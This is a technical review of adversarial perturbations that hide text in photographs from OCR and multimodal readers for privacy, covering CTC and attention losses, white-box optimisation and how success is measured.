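# Adversarial perturbations that keep text in photographs unreadable to machines

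## How machines read text in photographs and how a perturbation interferes

An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image that makes a model give a wrong output while a person sees much the same picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, dates the first effective method against neural networks to 2013. Researchers have mostly treated these perturbations as a security flaw, but they might also protect privacy. Photographs contain street signs, name badges, licence plates, letters and screens, and software can now transcribe these in bulk. Perturbing a photograph before publishing it might stop software from reading the words while friends still can. *The Best Protection is Attack* (2023) proposes this use for scene text, which is text that appears in everyday photographs.

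Suppose someone photographs a parcel on a doorstep and posts the picture in a neighbourhood group to show that the parcel has arrived. The label gives a surname, the address 14 MILL LANE and a tracking number. The *protector* is whoever alters the picture to hide these details from machines. The *reader* is the model, or the party using it, that tries to extract them.

### From the photograph to a string of characters

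A detector first marks the regions of the photograph that seem to contain text, and the software cuts each region out as a crop. A second model, the recogniser, then turns each crop into a string of characters. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Text Recognition in the Wild*, call these tasks text detection and text recognition, and a system that does both an end-to-end system. A perturbation can interfere with either task. If the detector misses some text, the recogniser never receives it, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, note that later stages cannot recover text lost in this way.

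*What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2019) divides text recognition into four stages. The recogniser straightens a curved or tilted crop (some models skip this), extracts features that keep the shapes of characters and suppress font, colour and background, relates neighbouring features so that context can help resolve ambiguous ones, and predicts the characters. CRNN, an influential early design from *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015), scales every crop to a height of 32 pixels and produces a row of feature vectors from left to right, each describing one narrow slice of the image. The scaling makes it harder to protect a photograph, because the pixel values that reach the network differ slightly from those in the published image.

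Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is one way to turn that row into a word. The recogniser labels each slice with a character or a blank, merges neighbouring repeats and then drops the blanks. For the word MILL, the labels might run M M – I – L L – L, with dashes for blanks. Only the blank between the two groups of L preserves the double letter, so a perturbation that turns it into an L makes the output MIL. According to *SVTRv2* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024), CTC readers are common in deployed software because they are simple and fast. Their weaknesses are that they rely on text running left to right in a nearly straight line and that most designs make little use of linguistic context.

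An attention decoder writes one character at a time. At each step it reweighs the parts of the image and considers the characters already written, so after M, I and L, a second L becomes likely because of spelling as well as the image. *Scene Text Detection and Recognition* (2018) describes such a decoder as an implicit language model and says that CTC matches characters to pixels more closely. In *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, Zhang (2026) sorted standard test images by how rare the word was and how unusual its letter combinations were. Nine specialised English recognisers scored 10 to 18 percentage points lower on the rarest combinations than on middling ones. Zhang attributes the drop to the character-by-character decoder, which replaces the text on the sign with a word it resembles, such as VEHICLES for VEICHLES. Even before any perturbation, an uncommon surname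 on a parcel label is therefore slightly more likely to be misread than the word LANE. The same tendency can also undo a perturbation by restoring a common word from damaged visual evidence.

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, often skip the separate cropping step. In the architecture Li and colleagues describe, a vision encoder converts the image into visual tokens (vectors that carry its content), a further layer maps these into the language model's own representation, and the language model generates text conditioned on them. The user asks for a transcription in ordinary words. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), for instance, prompts the model to transcribe all visible text exactly as it appears and to mark unclear words as illegible. Models do not always follow such instructions. Where compression or low resolution weakens the visual evidence, they may rely on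 learned regularities and invent text or leave it out. They can also answer questions about the whole scene, so a user could ask whose parcel this is without requesting a transcription.

None of these designs has replaced the others. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) presents a specialised reader with five million parameters that rivals models with billions of parameters on document text, although the largest models still made fewer errors in its comparison. A reader that small needs little computation per picture, which makes it practical to run over millions of them. Someone protecting the parcel photograph has to account for all of these designs and will rarely know which one is in use.

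### Scanned pages and scene text

Optical character recognition (OCR) is the machine reading of text in images. In its older sense, the term covered only printed or scanned pages, and much of the early work on fooling text readers dealt with those. Scene text recognition (STR) is harder. Chen and colleagues note that a scanned page has a plain background, regular type in one colour, even lighting and a frontal view, while text in a street or on a doorstep can sit on any surface, in any typeface and at any angle, and blur, shadow or low resolution may degrade it.

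That difficulty once gave people some privacy, but it is shrinking. Li and colleagues compile results on IIIT5K, a set of 3,000 cropped word images from the web. CRNN reads 82.9% of the words correctly and the 2024 model SVTRv2 reads 97.7%, with both trained on the same synthetic data. They also report a test that recaptured 1,355 document pages under five conditions, including warping, poor light and skew. A conventional toolkit's score dropped from 84.7 on flat scans to 38.0 on skewed photographs, while every generative system they list stayed above 85 throughout.

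The privacy problem also arises mostly in everyday photographs. People usually scan a page because they want its text in a computer, but the text in a snapshot tends to be there by accident, and the photographer may not have noticed it. *Visual Content Privacy Protection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to protect images and video, lists personal names, addresses and licence plates among the sensitive information that scene text reveals.

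### Sizes, aims and measures

Someone protecting a photograph has to keep the perturbation small, and researchers define "small" in several ways. An L-infinity limit caps the change to any single pixel value, so the perturbation can faintly alter the whole picture. An L2 limit caps the total change, counting large changes more heavily. An L0 limit caps the number of changed pixels, which allows strong changes in a few places. *The Best Protection is Attack* takes this last approach, altering only a few pixels of each text image. These limits only approximate visibility. A perturbation of the same L2 size can be invisible as faint noise across a brick wall but obvious as a dark dot on a white label.

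An *untargeted* perturbation is designed to make the machine output any wrong string, while a *targeted* one is designed to produce a chosen string, such as HILL ROAD for MILL LANE. Targeting is harder, but it lets the protector choose what the machine outputs, whereas the search for an untargeted perturbation may stop as soon as one letter is wrong.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
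| L-infinity | Largest change to any pixel value | Under a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel at 120 can move to anything from 112 to 128 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | Four pixel values that each move by 3 give √36 = 6 |
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | Ten pixels in a crop of 32 × 100 are about 0.3% of it |
| Edit distance | Fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another | MILL LANE to HILL LAN takes 2 |
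| Character error rate (CER) | Edit distance divided by the length of the true text | 2 errors in the 9 characters of MILL LANE, counting the space, give 22% |
| Attack success rate | Share of images that meet the study's own criterion | 90 misread crops out of 100 give 90% |

The measures in the last two rows can differ widely. If a perturbation causes exactly one wrong letter in 90 out of 100 ten-letter words, the success rate is 90% when any error counts, but the CER is only 9%, and a person who saw the outputs could guess nearly every word. Yuan, He and colleagues (2018), who describe their attack as the first on this kind of reader, achieved a success rate above 99.9% in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*. That figure shows that the recogniser was easy to mislead, but not how much of each word a snooper could still recover.

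Methods differ most in what they require the protector to know. In the *white-box* setting, the protector has the model's structure and weights and can use them to compute how to change each pixel to worsen the output. In the *black-box* setting, the protector has neither. One option is then to query the model repeatedly and learn from its outputs. NIST reports that recent techniques against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other option is *transfer*, in which the protector computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it also misleads the real one. Transfer may be the only option for the parcel photograph, because the protector does not know who will collect the picture or which model will read it, and so may have no model to query. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (2024) identifies moving from white-box to black-box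 conditions as a main task for the field. It adds that attacks with few queries are harder against a text reader than against a classifier because a text reader's output is sequential.

### The attacker as protector

Nearly all of this research uses security terms, in which the person who perturbs the image is the attacker and the model is the victim. In this report, the perturbation protects the text, so what the papers call an "attack" is the protection, a "defence" is a countermeasure that helps the machine recover the text, and a "robust" model is one that can still read the protected photograph.

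Researchers in adversarial machine learning often assume that attackers are bad and defenders good. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) examined the impact statements of 88 papers on the subject from NeurIPS 2020, a leading conference in the field. They found that 38 papers made this assumption, only 8 rejected it, and the other 42 gave no clear indication. Albert and colleagues argue that such values keep researchers from noticing beneficial uses of attacks, such as resisting surveillance. Others have since explicitly reversed the assumption. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) treats the adversary as an ally who can, for example, expose violations of privacy.

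A perturbation that serves an attacker may not serve someone protecting text, because the two have different goals. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, misread individual words in a document as their antonyms. Changing one word can be enough for a saboteur who wants to reverse the document's meaning, but it does not keep the document private, because the software still reads the rest. Song and Shmatikov also list transfer to other models among the limitations of their method. A saboteur can often accept this limitation after choosing one system to fool, but a protector has to fool every system that may ever process the published photograph, since one correct reading is enough to expose the text.

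### Compared with blurring and masking

The usual way to hide text in a picture is to destroy it. Google blurs licence plates in Street View, and other tools paint over text or fill its place with the surrounding colour. Zhao and colleagues sort methods of hiding text by whether they work against software, human viewers or both. They observe that hiding text from people tends to hide it from software too, but the reverse is not true. A black bar over the address on a parcel label blocks both, while a perturbation leaves the address readable to anyone who looks at the picture. The perturbation can't stop a person from copying the address by hand, but it is meant to obstruct software that collects text from more pictures than people could read themselves.

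In most parcel photographs, covering the label with a black bar is better than perturbing it, because nobody needs to read the label. Perturbation is useful when the text must stay legible to people, as with a shop sign, a conference badge, a protest banner, or a letter meant for a friend.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues places scene text under "non-biometric" protection against software and lists only four methods for it, compared with eighteen for the identity and attributes of faces. All four rely on adversarial perturbation. Three need white-box access, and the fourth, from 2023, needs only the model's output. The survey classes Yuan and colleagues' method as an attack on printed-text OCR, although that method's case study was scene text. According to the survey, these methods as a group keep the picture natural, but they often need a lot of computation and may work only against the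 model they were designed for.

### Five conditions for protection

A perturbation protects the text in a photograph if all of the following hold.

1. The output is wrong. The reader returns something other than 14 MILL LANE, or nothing at all.
2. The wrong output does not reveal the text. "14 MILL LAME" is an error, and it still gives the address away to anyone with a list of streets.
3. The protector need not know the reader's model. A method that requires the weights of a stranger's software is of little use on a doorstep.
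4. The effect survives handling, countermeasures and later models. Platforms may compress and resize what people upload, a determined reader can filter the image before trying again, and a picture posted today will still be online when better models arrive.
5. People can still read the text. Without this, a black bar does the job more reliably.

The fifth condition conflicts with the others. A stronger perturbation is more likely to garble the whole string, carry over to an unknown model and survive compression, but also more likely to spoil the picture. Song and Shmatikov encountered a similar problem when they considered printing their altered text on paper. The changes had to be so large that Tesseract generally rejected the images as too noisy. That outcome would be good enough for someone trying to protect text, provided that people could still read the words.

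## How attacking a text reader differs from attacking a classifier

A classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "lorry". It scores every label and picks the highest, so an attack succeeds as soon as a wrong label scores higher than the right one. Researchers developed the standard attacks for classifiers, and many of these attacks rely on a *loss*, a number that is low when the model's output agrees with a given answer and high when it does not. Anyone who has the model can compute how each pixel affects the loss, then change the pixels to raise the loss for the right answer or to lower it for a chosen wrong one.

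A text reader outputs a string, and it is less obvious what the loss should measure or when such an attack has succeeded.

### Three kinds of error

There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, and a text reader may also output strings of other lengths, or nothing. As Carlini and Wagner point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), no model can score every possible string separately. Instead, the network scores individual characters and a decoder assembles them into a string. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, which transcribes speech, but it uses CTC, so much of what they found is also relevant to text readers that use CTC.

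A classifier can only confuse one label with another, but a text reader can also add or drop characters. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the word "coat", which may come out as "cost" (a substitution), "coats" (an insertion) or "cot" (a deletion).

The best outcome for someone hiding an address is for the text reader to output nothing, because a snooper learns nothing from an empty output. An ordinary classifier always picks a label, so it can't be made to do this. Carlini and Wagner found it easier to make DeepSpeech, a speech recognizer, transcribe nothing than to make it transcribe a chosen phrase. They measured the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording, so a more negative figure means a quieter perturbation. With their first method, a chosen phrase required −31 dB on average, while an empty transcript required less than −45 dB. Photographs may behave differently,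 but a CTC text reader can also output a blank at every slice of the image.

Insertions can push the character error rate above 100%, because the output can contain more wrong characters than the true text has in total. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, achieved this on lines of handwriting with perturbations too faint to notice. They attacked TrOCR, which outputs tokens (short pieces of words) one after another. In one example, they made the perturbation ten times stronger, and TrOCR output part of the alphabet and then kept repeating "k /". The error rate fell because this output was shorter than the earlier nonsense. Neither output revealed the sentence, so the lower error rate did not make the text any less private.

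A text reader's output can have a high error rate and still leak the text completely. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) perturbed a demonstration page for DeepSeek-OCR, a multimodal model that transcribes whole documents. The model fell into a loop, and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. This is a very large error by edit distance, but the model kept repeating a sentence from the page nearly word for word.

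### The CTC loss adds up alignments

A CTC reader can arrive at the same word through many different rows of slice labels. The photographs used for training come with the right word but not with the position of each letter. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains how the loss gets around this. It takes every *alignment*, meaning every row of labels that yields the word after the reader merges repeats and drops blanks, and adds up their probabilities:

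CTC loss = −log Σ p₁(a₁) × p₂(a₂) × … × pₙ(aₙ)

Here n is the number of slices, p₁(a₁) is the probability the network gives label a₁ at the first slice, and so on. The sum runs over all alignments of the word. By Hannun's formula, the word LANE has about 4.3 million alignments on 25 slices. The computer doesn't have to list them all, because it can merge alignments that have reached the same letter at the same slice and add their probabilities. The result is a differentiable function, so an attacker can use it just as they would use a classifier's loss.

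Spoiling a single alignment therefore achieves little. If a perturbation moves the evidence for the N in LANE one slice to the right, the reader still outputs LANE. The protector has to reduce the total probability of all the alignments that produce the word.

The CTC loss also makes an attack change more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target ABCD when the output is already ABCX. Only the X needs to change, but lowering the loss also makes the A more like an A. They first ran the attack with the CTC loss to find an alignment, then held that alignment fixed and treated each slice as a small classification problem, optimizing it only until the desired label scored highest. This reduced the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB. With the alignment fixed, a CTC reader is effectively a row of classifiers, and a loss designed for classifiers works well on it.

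### The same network with a different decoder

That improvement had a drawback, which a small example can explain. Suppose an image has only two slices, and at each one the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. There are four possible alignments.

| First slice | Second slice | Probability | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | blank | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | nothing |
| a | blank | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
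| blank | a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
| a | a | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | a |

The simplest method, called best-path or greedy decoding, takes the most probable label at each slice. Here it outputs nothing, because the most probable single alignment is two blanks. But the three alignments that yield "a" have a combined probability of 0.64, so a decoder that adds up the probabilities of alignments that yield the same text before choosing would output "a". With the same image and network, the perturbation therefore removes the letter from one decoder's output but not from the other's.

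The protector can overcome the second decoder by lowering the letter's probability further. Best-path decoding omits the letter once its probability at each slice drops below 0.5. The second decoder, which sums over alignments, omits it only when the probability that both slices are blank exceeds 0.5, which happens once the letter's probability at each slice falls below about 0.29.

Real decoders cannot add up every alignment of every string, so they use beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising candidates at each slice and combines the alignments that lead to the same text. Song and Shmatikov report that Tesseract decodes this way. DeepSpeech normally does too, with 500 candidates. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) reports that considering so many candidates makes decoding more robust, but it switched DeepSpeech to greedy decoding before attacking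 it. Carlini and Wagner's quieter perturbations were also guaranteed to work only under greedy decoding. Under beam search, the output was often closer to the target phrase than to the original but did not exactly match the target.

For the parcel photograph, a test against greedy decoding may overstate the protection, because a snooper can run the same network with a more thorough decoder. The snooper can also add a language model. Hannun describes decoders that multiply the probability of each candidate string by how plausible it is as language, which would favour LANE over LAME even if M looked slightly more likely from the image. Correcting the decoded text against a dictionary can have a similar effect.

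### Context between characters

An attention decoder has no alignments to add up. The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its characters, each given the image and the characters before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

Attention loss = −log [ p(c₁ | image) × p(c₂ | image, c₁) × … × p(cₘ | image, c₁, …, cₘ₋₁) ]

For MILL, the last factor is the probability of an L given the image and the letters M, I and L. The loss always takes the earlier letters from the word in the formula. When the decoder reads an image, it uses its own previous output instead, so if a perturbation turns the M into an H, every later prediction depends on a different prefix. This may cause more errors, or the decoder may still get the remaining letters right and output HILL.

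Because the logarithm turns the product of the character probabilities into a sum, one very improbable character can dominate the loss. If a perturbation lowers the probability of one letter in an eight-letter word to one in a million and leaves the other seven at 0.99, the loss is about 13.9. If it instead lowers all eight to 0.2, the loss is only about 12.9, although several letters may now be misread. A protector who only maximises this loss may end up with one ruined letter in an otherwise readable word.

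*What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the loss for targeted attacks on attention decoders by keeping only the terms for the characters the attacker wants to change and treating the other terms as constant. This is an approximation, since the other terms also depend on the altered image, but the attack nearly always succeeded in the paper's tests.

CTC, by contrast, treats the label at each slice as independent of the labels at other slices, given the image. Hannun illustrates this weakness with a recording of someone saying "triple A", which could be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is A, the rest should be "AA" and not "riple A", but CTC can't make the later letters depend on the first.

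Context still influences a CTC reader at an earlier stage. Many of these networks contain recurrent layers, which pass information along the row of slices, so the features at one letter depend partly on its neighbours. Song and Shmatikov found that an attacker therefore can't simply compute adversarial images of single characters and paste them into words. In their example, a perturbation that makes the reader misread "include" as "exclude" may fail to turn "internally" into "externally", even though both changes replace "in" with "ex". Nor can an attacker simply copy an altered word from one document to another. The paper gives no failure rate for pasted characters, so it is unclear how often pasting might still work by luck.

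Older OCR programs cut a line into separate characters and classified each one, so an adversarial letter could in principle work wherever it appeared, provided that the program cut the line in the same places. Networks that read a whole line at once introduced the dependence on context. A protector facing one of these networks has to compute the perturbation for MILL LANE as it appears on this particular label.

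### What happens when one digit changes

To see how a perturbation changes a string, Yuan and colleagues built a simpler reading task. They joined handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into strings that fitted in 32 × 100 pixels, and trained a CTC reader on them. They then used a targeted attack to change one digit and leave the rest alone. For example, they tried to make the reader output 294500 (an insertion), 245500 (the insertion of a repeated digit), 29500 (a substitution) or 2400 (a deletion) instead of 24500. They examined 100 adversarial images for each of the four operations.

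In the alignment, only the labels close to the edited digit moved. The perturbation first appeared along the edges of the digits around that position, where small changes to the pixels affected the loss most. The labels usually settled within 100 steps. After that, the prediction stayed the same and the attack mainly made the perturbation smaller. For a few steps the perturbation looked like the target digit, but it later faded into an abstract pattern that people could not recognise.

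This is consistent with the failure of pasted characters. A perturbation can affect only one digit while still depending on the surrounding features for its effect, so it may fail when the digit is placed next to different neighbours.

The digit experiment also favoured local changes because strings of digits have no spelling, the attack deliberately held the other digits fixed, and the reader used CTC. An attention decoder reading English words might well misread later letters after a single error. Local changes would also be of little use to someone protecting an address or tracking number, because altering only the second digit leaves all the others readable.

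### Long words and the definition of success

Suppose that after a perturbation the reader still gets each character right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It then reads a three-letter word correctly with probability 0.86, an eight-letter word with probability 0.66, and a 20-character tracking number with probability 0.36. If any error counts as a successful attack, the success rates are 14%, 34% and 64%, although the expected character error rate is 5% in all three cases.

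The same arithmetic makes a targeted attack harder. If the protector can force each character to a chosen value with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, an eight-character word comes out as planned only 66% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since neighbouring characters share features, but success still generally falls as words get longer. This makes success rates hard to compare between a study that used short words and one that used long ones.

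In experiments, a chosen string was harder to produce when it required more changes. Against CRNN, Xu and colleagues needed an average of 14.1 steps to change one character of a street-scene word to a chosen one, and 26.1 steps to change two. Against TRBA, a more accurate reader with an attention decoder, the averages were 42.1 and 72.2. In speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner found that each additional character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion, but a longer original phrase made any target easier to reach. They suggest the attack can silence the sounds it does not need and keep those that already fit, which would be impossible in a system without deletions.

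Making a text reader replace even one token with a chosen alternative can be difficult when the rest of the line must stay the same. Beerens and Higham tried to replace one random token in each line with the token that TrOCR ranked tenth at that position. Their best method succeeded on 25.7% of the images, although faint untargeted perturbations could turn whole lines into nonsense.

Counting any error as a successful attack isn't useful for a full page of text, because machines make errors on unaltered pages too. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, tested ways to make university assignments hard for software to read. Tesseract had a character error rate of 2.3% on the unaltered pages, which averaged about 2,800 characters, or dozens of errors on a typical page. Sun and colleagues used a much stricter criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the new output had a similarity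 of at most 0.05 to the original transcription, where 1 means identical. None of the nine pages in their pilot met that standard.

These definitions affect how an attack is computed as well as how its results are reported. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, argues that an attack should ideally maximise a loss that worsens the measure used to judge the output. In tasks with structured outputs such as strings, that measure often differs from the loss used in training. Edit distance, for example, changes only in whole numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves it unchanged and provides no useful gradient for an attack that needs one. *Houdini* (2017) proposes a smooth substitute that tracks the real measure closely enough to guide the attack.

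The choice of loss can also change which attack performs best. Beerens and Higham compared two standard attacks on TrOCR. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error, did more damage when the perturbation had to be very small. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, did more damage when the perturbation could be larger. They attribute this to the two losses. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops acting on a token once any other token replaces it, even one that shares most of its letters, while the fast gradient sign method keeps lowering the probability of the correct token.

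### Do classifier attacks carry over?

Xu and colleagues argue that popular attacks designed for single labels, including the two just described, "cannot be used" on scene text readers because these readers have diverse and complex loss functions. They give this as their reason for developing a new method.

Attacks on classifiers can be adapted to text readers, mostly by changing the loss. Yuan and colleagues adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to a scene text reader by replacing the classifier's loss with the CTC loss. They left the rest of the attack largely the same, including the penalty on the size of the perturbation and the method of keeping pixel values within their valid range. Song and Shmatikov write that the attack cannot be applied directly to OCR, and they also combine the CTC loss with the same method of keeping pixel values valid. Beerens and Higham describe moving the fast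 gradient sign method to TrOCR as straightforward, since they only had to add up the losses of the individual tokens.

Xu and colleagues' method has the same overall form as the attacks it is meant to replace. It minimises an attack loss plus a weighted penalty on the squared size of the perturbation. It adds an optimiser that takes larger steps and losses for both CTC and attention decoders. They present the benefit as speed, so the earlier attacks are evidently usable, though slow. Their method needs tens of steps, while the Carlini–Wagner attack and Yuan and colleagues' version usually need hundreds or more.

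Not every classifier attack works equally well against text readers. Carlini and Wagner found a similar limit in speech recognition, where a single gradient step could make the speech recognizer DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase but could not make it output a chosen one. Moving in the gradient's direction lowered the CTC loss at first, but the loss levelled off well before the output matched the target. They attributed this to the audio preprocessing and the many recurrent steps, which make the output respond less predictably to larger changes. Text readers lack the audio preprocessing, but the single-step method also did poorly in Beerens and Higham's targeted test, succeeding on 8.5% of the images against 25.7% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

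The difference is larger when the protector sees only the output. Some black-box attacks on classifiers search for the *decision boundary*, the point at which a growing perturbation changes the label. Salaun and colleagues apply three such attacks to OCR programs by treating the whole output string as the label. Sun and colleagues object that strings have no defined decision boundary, and instead score each output by its similarity to the original transcription. One can always define the boundary as the point where the string changes at all, which is enough for the older attacks to run. On a full page, however, crossing that boundary may only remove a comma from the output, which does little to hide the text.

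For a protector who has the model, attacking a text reader differs from attacking a classifier mostly in the loss function, which is routine to replace. The success criterion differs more fundamentally, because a wrong string can be anything from a harmless typo to no text at all, and standard attacks aren't designed to favor the latter. Xu and colleagues, for example, stop as soon as the edit distance is above zero, which for the parcel label could mean stopping at 14 MILL LAME. Someone using their method to protect an address would have to continue past the first error and check the full output with the strongest decoder a snooper is likely to have.

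## White-box methods: computing the perturbation from the model's gradients

A protector who has the reader's weights and has chosen a loss still needs to find an altered image that makes the reader fail but looks like the original. Most white-box methods for text treat this as a minimisation problem. Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both write it in this form:

minimise attack loss(x′) + λ × ‖x′ − x‖²

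Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ‖x′ − x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attack loss is the CTC or attention loss for the chosen wrong string in a targeted attack, or the negative of that loss for the true string in an untargeted attack.

The number λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalised. Suppose one altered crop fools the reader, with an attack loss of 0.1 and a squared distance of 4. Another crop looks better but doesn't fool the reader, with an attack loss of 3 and a squared distance of 0.5. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.5 and 3.05, so the minimisation selects the first crop. If λ is 10, the totals are 40.1 and 8, so it selects the second, even though that crop doesn't fool the reader.

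### The loop

No formula gives the best image directly, so the protector approaches it in small steps. Xu and colleagues' version runs as follows.

1. Start with no perturbation.
2. Feed the current image to the reader and compute the objective.
3. Work backwards through the network's layers to get the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the objective would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
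4. Scale the gradient to a fixed length and move all the pixels a short way in the direction that lowers the objective. The first steps have length 0.1 and later ones shrink towards 0.01.
5. Cut back any pixel change larger than 0.2. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this is a tenth of the full range, or about 25 levels on the usual 0–255 scale.
6. Read the new image. Stop if the output meets the criterion, and otherwise return to step 2.

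Several well-known attacks are variants of this loop. The fast gradient sign method stops after one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the permitted limit after each one. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* describes Xu and colleagues' method as essentially PGD applied to text readers.

Yuan and colleagues keep pixel values valid by writing each one as tanh(w), which lies between −1 and 1 for any w. They then optimise w without constraints.

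Step 3 requires every operation between the image and the loss to be differentiable, and released software often isn't. Beerens and Higham had to rewrite TrOCR's image preprocessing and carry out its decoding steps by hand, because gradients could not pass through the supplied functions. Song and Shmatikov loaded Tesseract's published weights into their own copy of its network, computed the perturbations there, and then tested the images on Tesseract itself.

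Someone protecting the parcel photograph would also need gradients through the cropping and scaling that come before recognition. Yuan et al. and Xu et al. avoided most of this work by perturbing already cropped word images.

### Replacing words in Tesseract's output

Song and Shmatikov wanted Tesseract to output plausible text with a different meaning. They took 120 pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, keeping only pairs that were the same part of speech and close in spelling, because similar words need smaller perturbations. They allowed an edit distance of 2 for words of up to five letters, 3 for six to nine letters and 4 for longer words. The pairs "glad" and "sad" and "presence" and "absence" both qualified.

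They rendered each word in 16 font styles and ran 1,000 steps per image. In 14 of the 16 styles, Tesseract output the antonym for at least 90% of the words. The rate ranged from 79% in regular Courier to 97% in three bold styles. The mean L2 distance was between 2.7 and 3.4.

They also altered details in an email from Hillary Clinton's published correspondence. Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and the signature "Terry" as "Jerry". These changes are closer than the antonyms to what someone protecting text needs, but they come from a single example with no success rate. When they replaced selected words in longer texts, Tesseract output the text they intended in 85% to 92% of cases.

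A protector who chooses a target similar to the true text, such as another believable date, gives the snooper no sign that anything is wrong, whereas gibberish might prompt a second attempt with other software. But anyone who suspects a perturbation can guess the true text more easily when it is only two or three edits from the target.

The perturbations did not work on other OCR programs. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the processing that precedes recognition. OCRopus, another open-source program, first turns every pixel black or white, which removes almost all of a faint perturbation. The older version of Tesseract reads one character at a time.

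Making a perturbation survive printing was harder still. They included different scalings of the image in the optimisation and drove the CTC loss very low, so that the network assigned high confidence to the wrong word. One image of "Superiority" still came out as "inferiority" after they printed it on A4 paper and scanned it. That image looked much noisier than a purely digital example, and its L2 distance of 14.3 was about five times as large. Tesseract usually rejects images that noisy, and it even rejected an image of "implicitly" with a distance of only 2.34, less than the average for any of the 16 font styles.

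### Why λ is hard to choose

Song and Shmatikov multiplied the attack loss, rather than the distance, by their constant c, so a large c has the same effect as a small λ. They needed a new value for each task, using 20 for single words (equivalent to a λ of 0.05), 25 and 30 for longer texts, and 200 where they replaced most of the words.

The loss and the squared distance are hard to weigh against each other because they have no common unit. One point of CTC loss might justify a large change to the pixels in one image and very little in another, depending on the typeface, the background and the model's confidence. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on CRNN with images from ICDAR 2013, a standard set of cropped scene words. They always targeted a common word of the same length as the true one, such as BUSINESS for IMPORTED.

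| How λ was set | Success | Mean L2 distance | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.57 | 1,622 |
| Fixed at 1 | 88.6% | 1.75 | 527 |
| Fixed at 10 | 53.4% | 0.44 | 180 |
| Binary search, 3 rounds | 100% | 1.64 | 1,532 |
| Binary search, 10 rounds | 100% | 1.58 | 2,139 |
| Learned during the attack | 100% | 2.15 | 480 |

No fixed value of λ did well on all three measures. The distance of 0.44 for λ = 10 is also misleadingly low, because the averages leave out failed attacks and so cover only the easier half of the images.

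Binary search looks for a suitable λ separately for each image. If a value works, the protector tries a larger one to get a fainter perturbation, and if it fails, a smaller one. This is reliable but slow, since every value requires a new run of up to 2,000 steps.

Yuan and colleagues instead let the attack learn the balance while it changes the image. They adapted an idea from multi-task learning, where one model has several goals and gives less weight to those it treats as noisier. Their objective has two adjustable weights, a for the distance and b for the CTC loss:

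minimise ‖x′ − x‖² / a + (CTC loss + 1) / b + log a + T × log b

T is the number of slices that the reader labels. The two logarithms prevent the minimisation from shrinking the total simply by making a and b very large.

Solving for the weights makes the effect clearer. For any given image, the best a equals the squared distance, and the best b equals (CTC loss + 1) / T. Substituting these values and dropping constants leaves

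log ‖x′ − x‖² + T × log(CTC loss + 1)

Only proportional changes now matter. Reducing the squared distance from 8 to 4 counts as much as reducing it from 2 to 1, so the same settings can suit images that differ widely in scale. But the attack can't solve for the weights at every step, because the first logarithm is minus infinity at zero distance, which would make the unaltered photograph the best solution. Adjusting the weights gradually along with the image avoids this in practice.

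The formula is also approximate. Yuan and colleagues derive it by assuming that only two alignments of the target word have a meaningful probability, although they report that assuming any number up to 50 works well.

The attack was much faster with the learned weights. On ICDAR 2013, SVT (words from Google Street View) and IIIT5K, it succeeded on 100%, 100% and 99.96% of images in about 480, 530 and 682 steps, compared with about 1,532, 1,443 and 4,098 steps for binary search with three rounds. However, the mean distance was 31%, 8% and 33% larger with the learned weights.

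Yuan and colleagues wanted a fast method for attacking real-time systems and generating training examples for defences. Someone with one parcel photograph has neither need and would do better to use the slower search, which leaves the picture cleaner. The faster method makes more sense for a service that perturbs every picture its users upload.

### Five readers, nine sets of images

Yuan and colleagues attacked one CTC reader, as did Song and Shmatikov. Xu and colleagues extended the approach to five readers published between 2015 and 2019: CRNN, Rosetta and STAR-Net, which use CTC, and RARE and TRBA, which use attention decoders. Their test images came from seven sets of real photographs and two synthetic sets.

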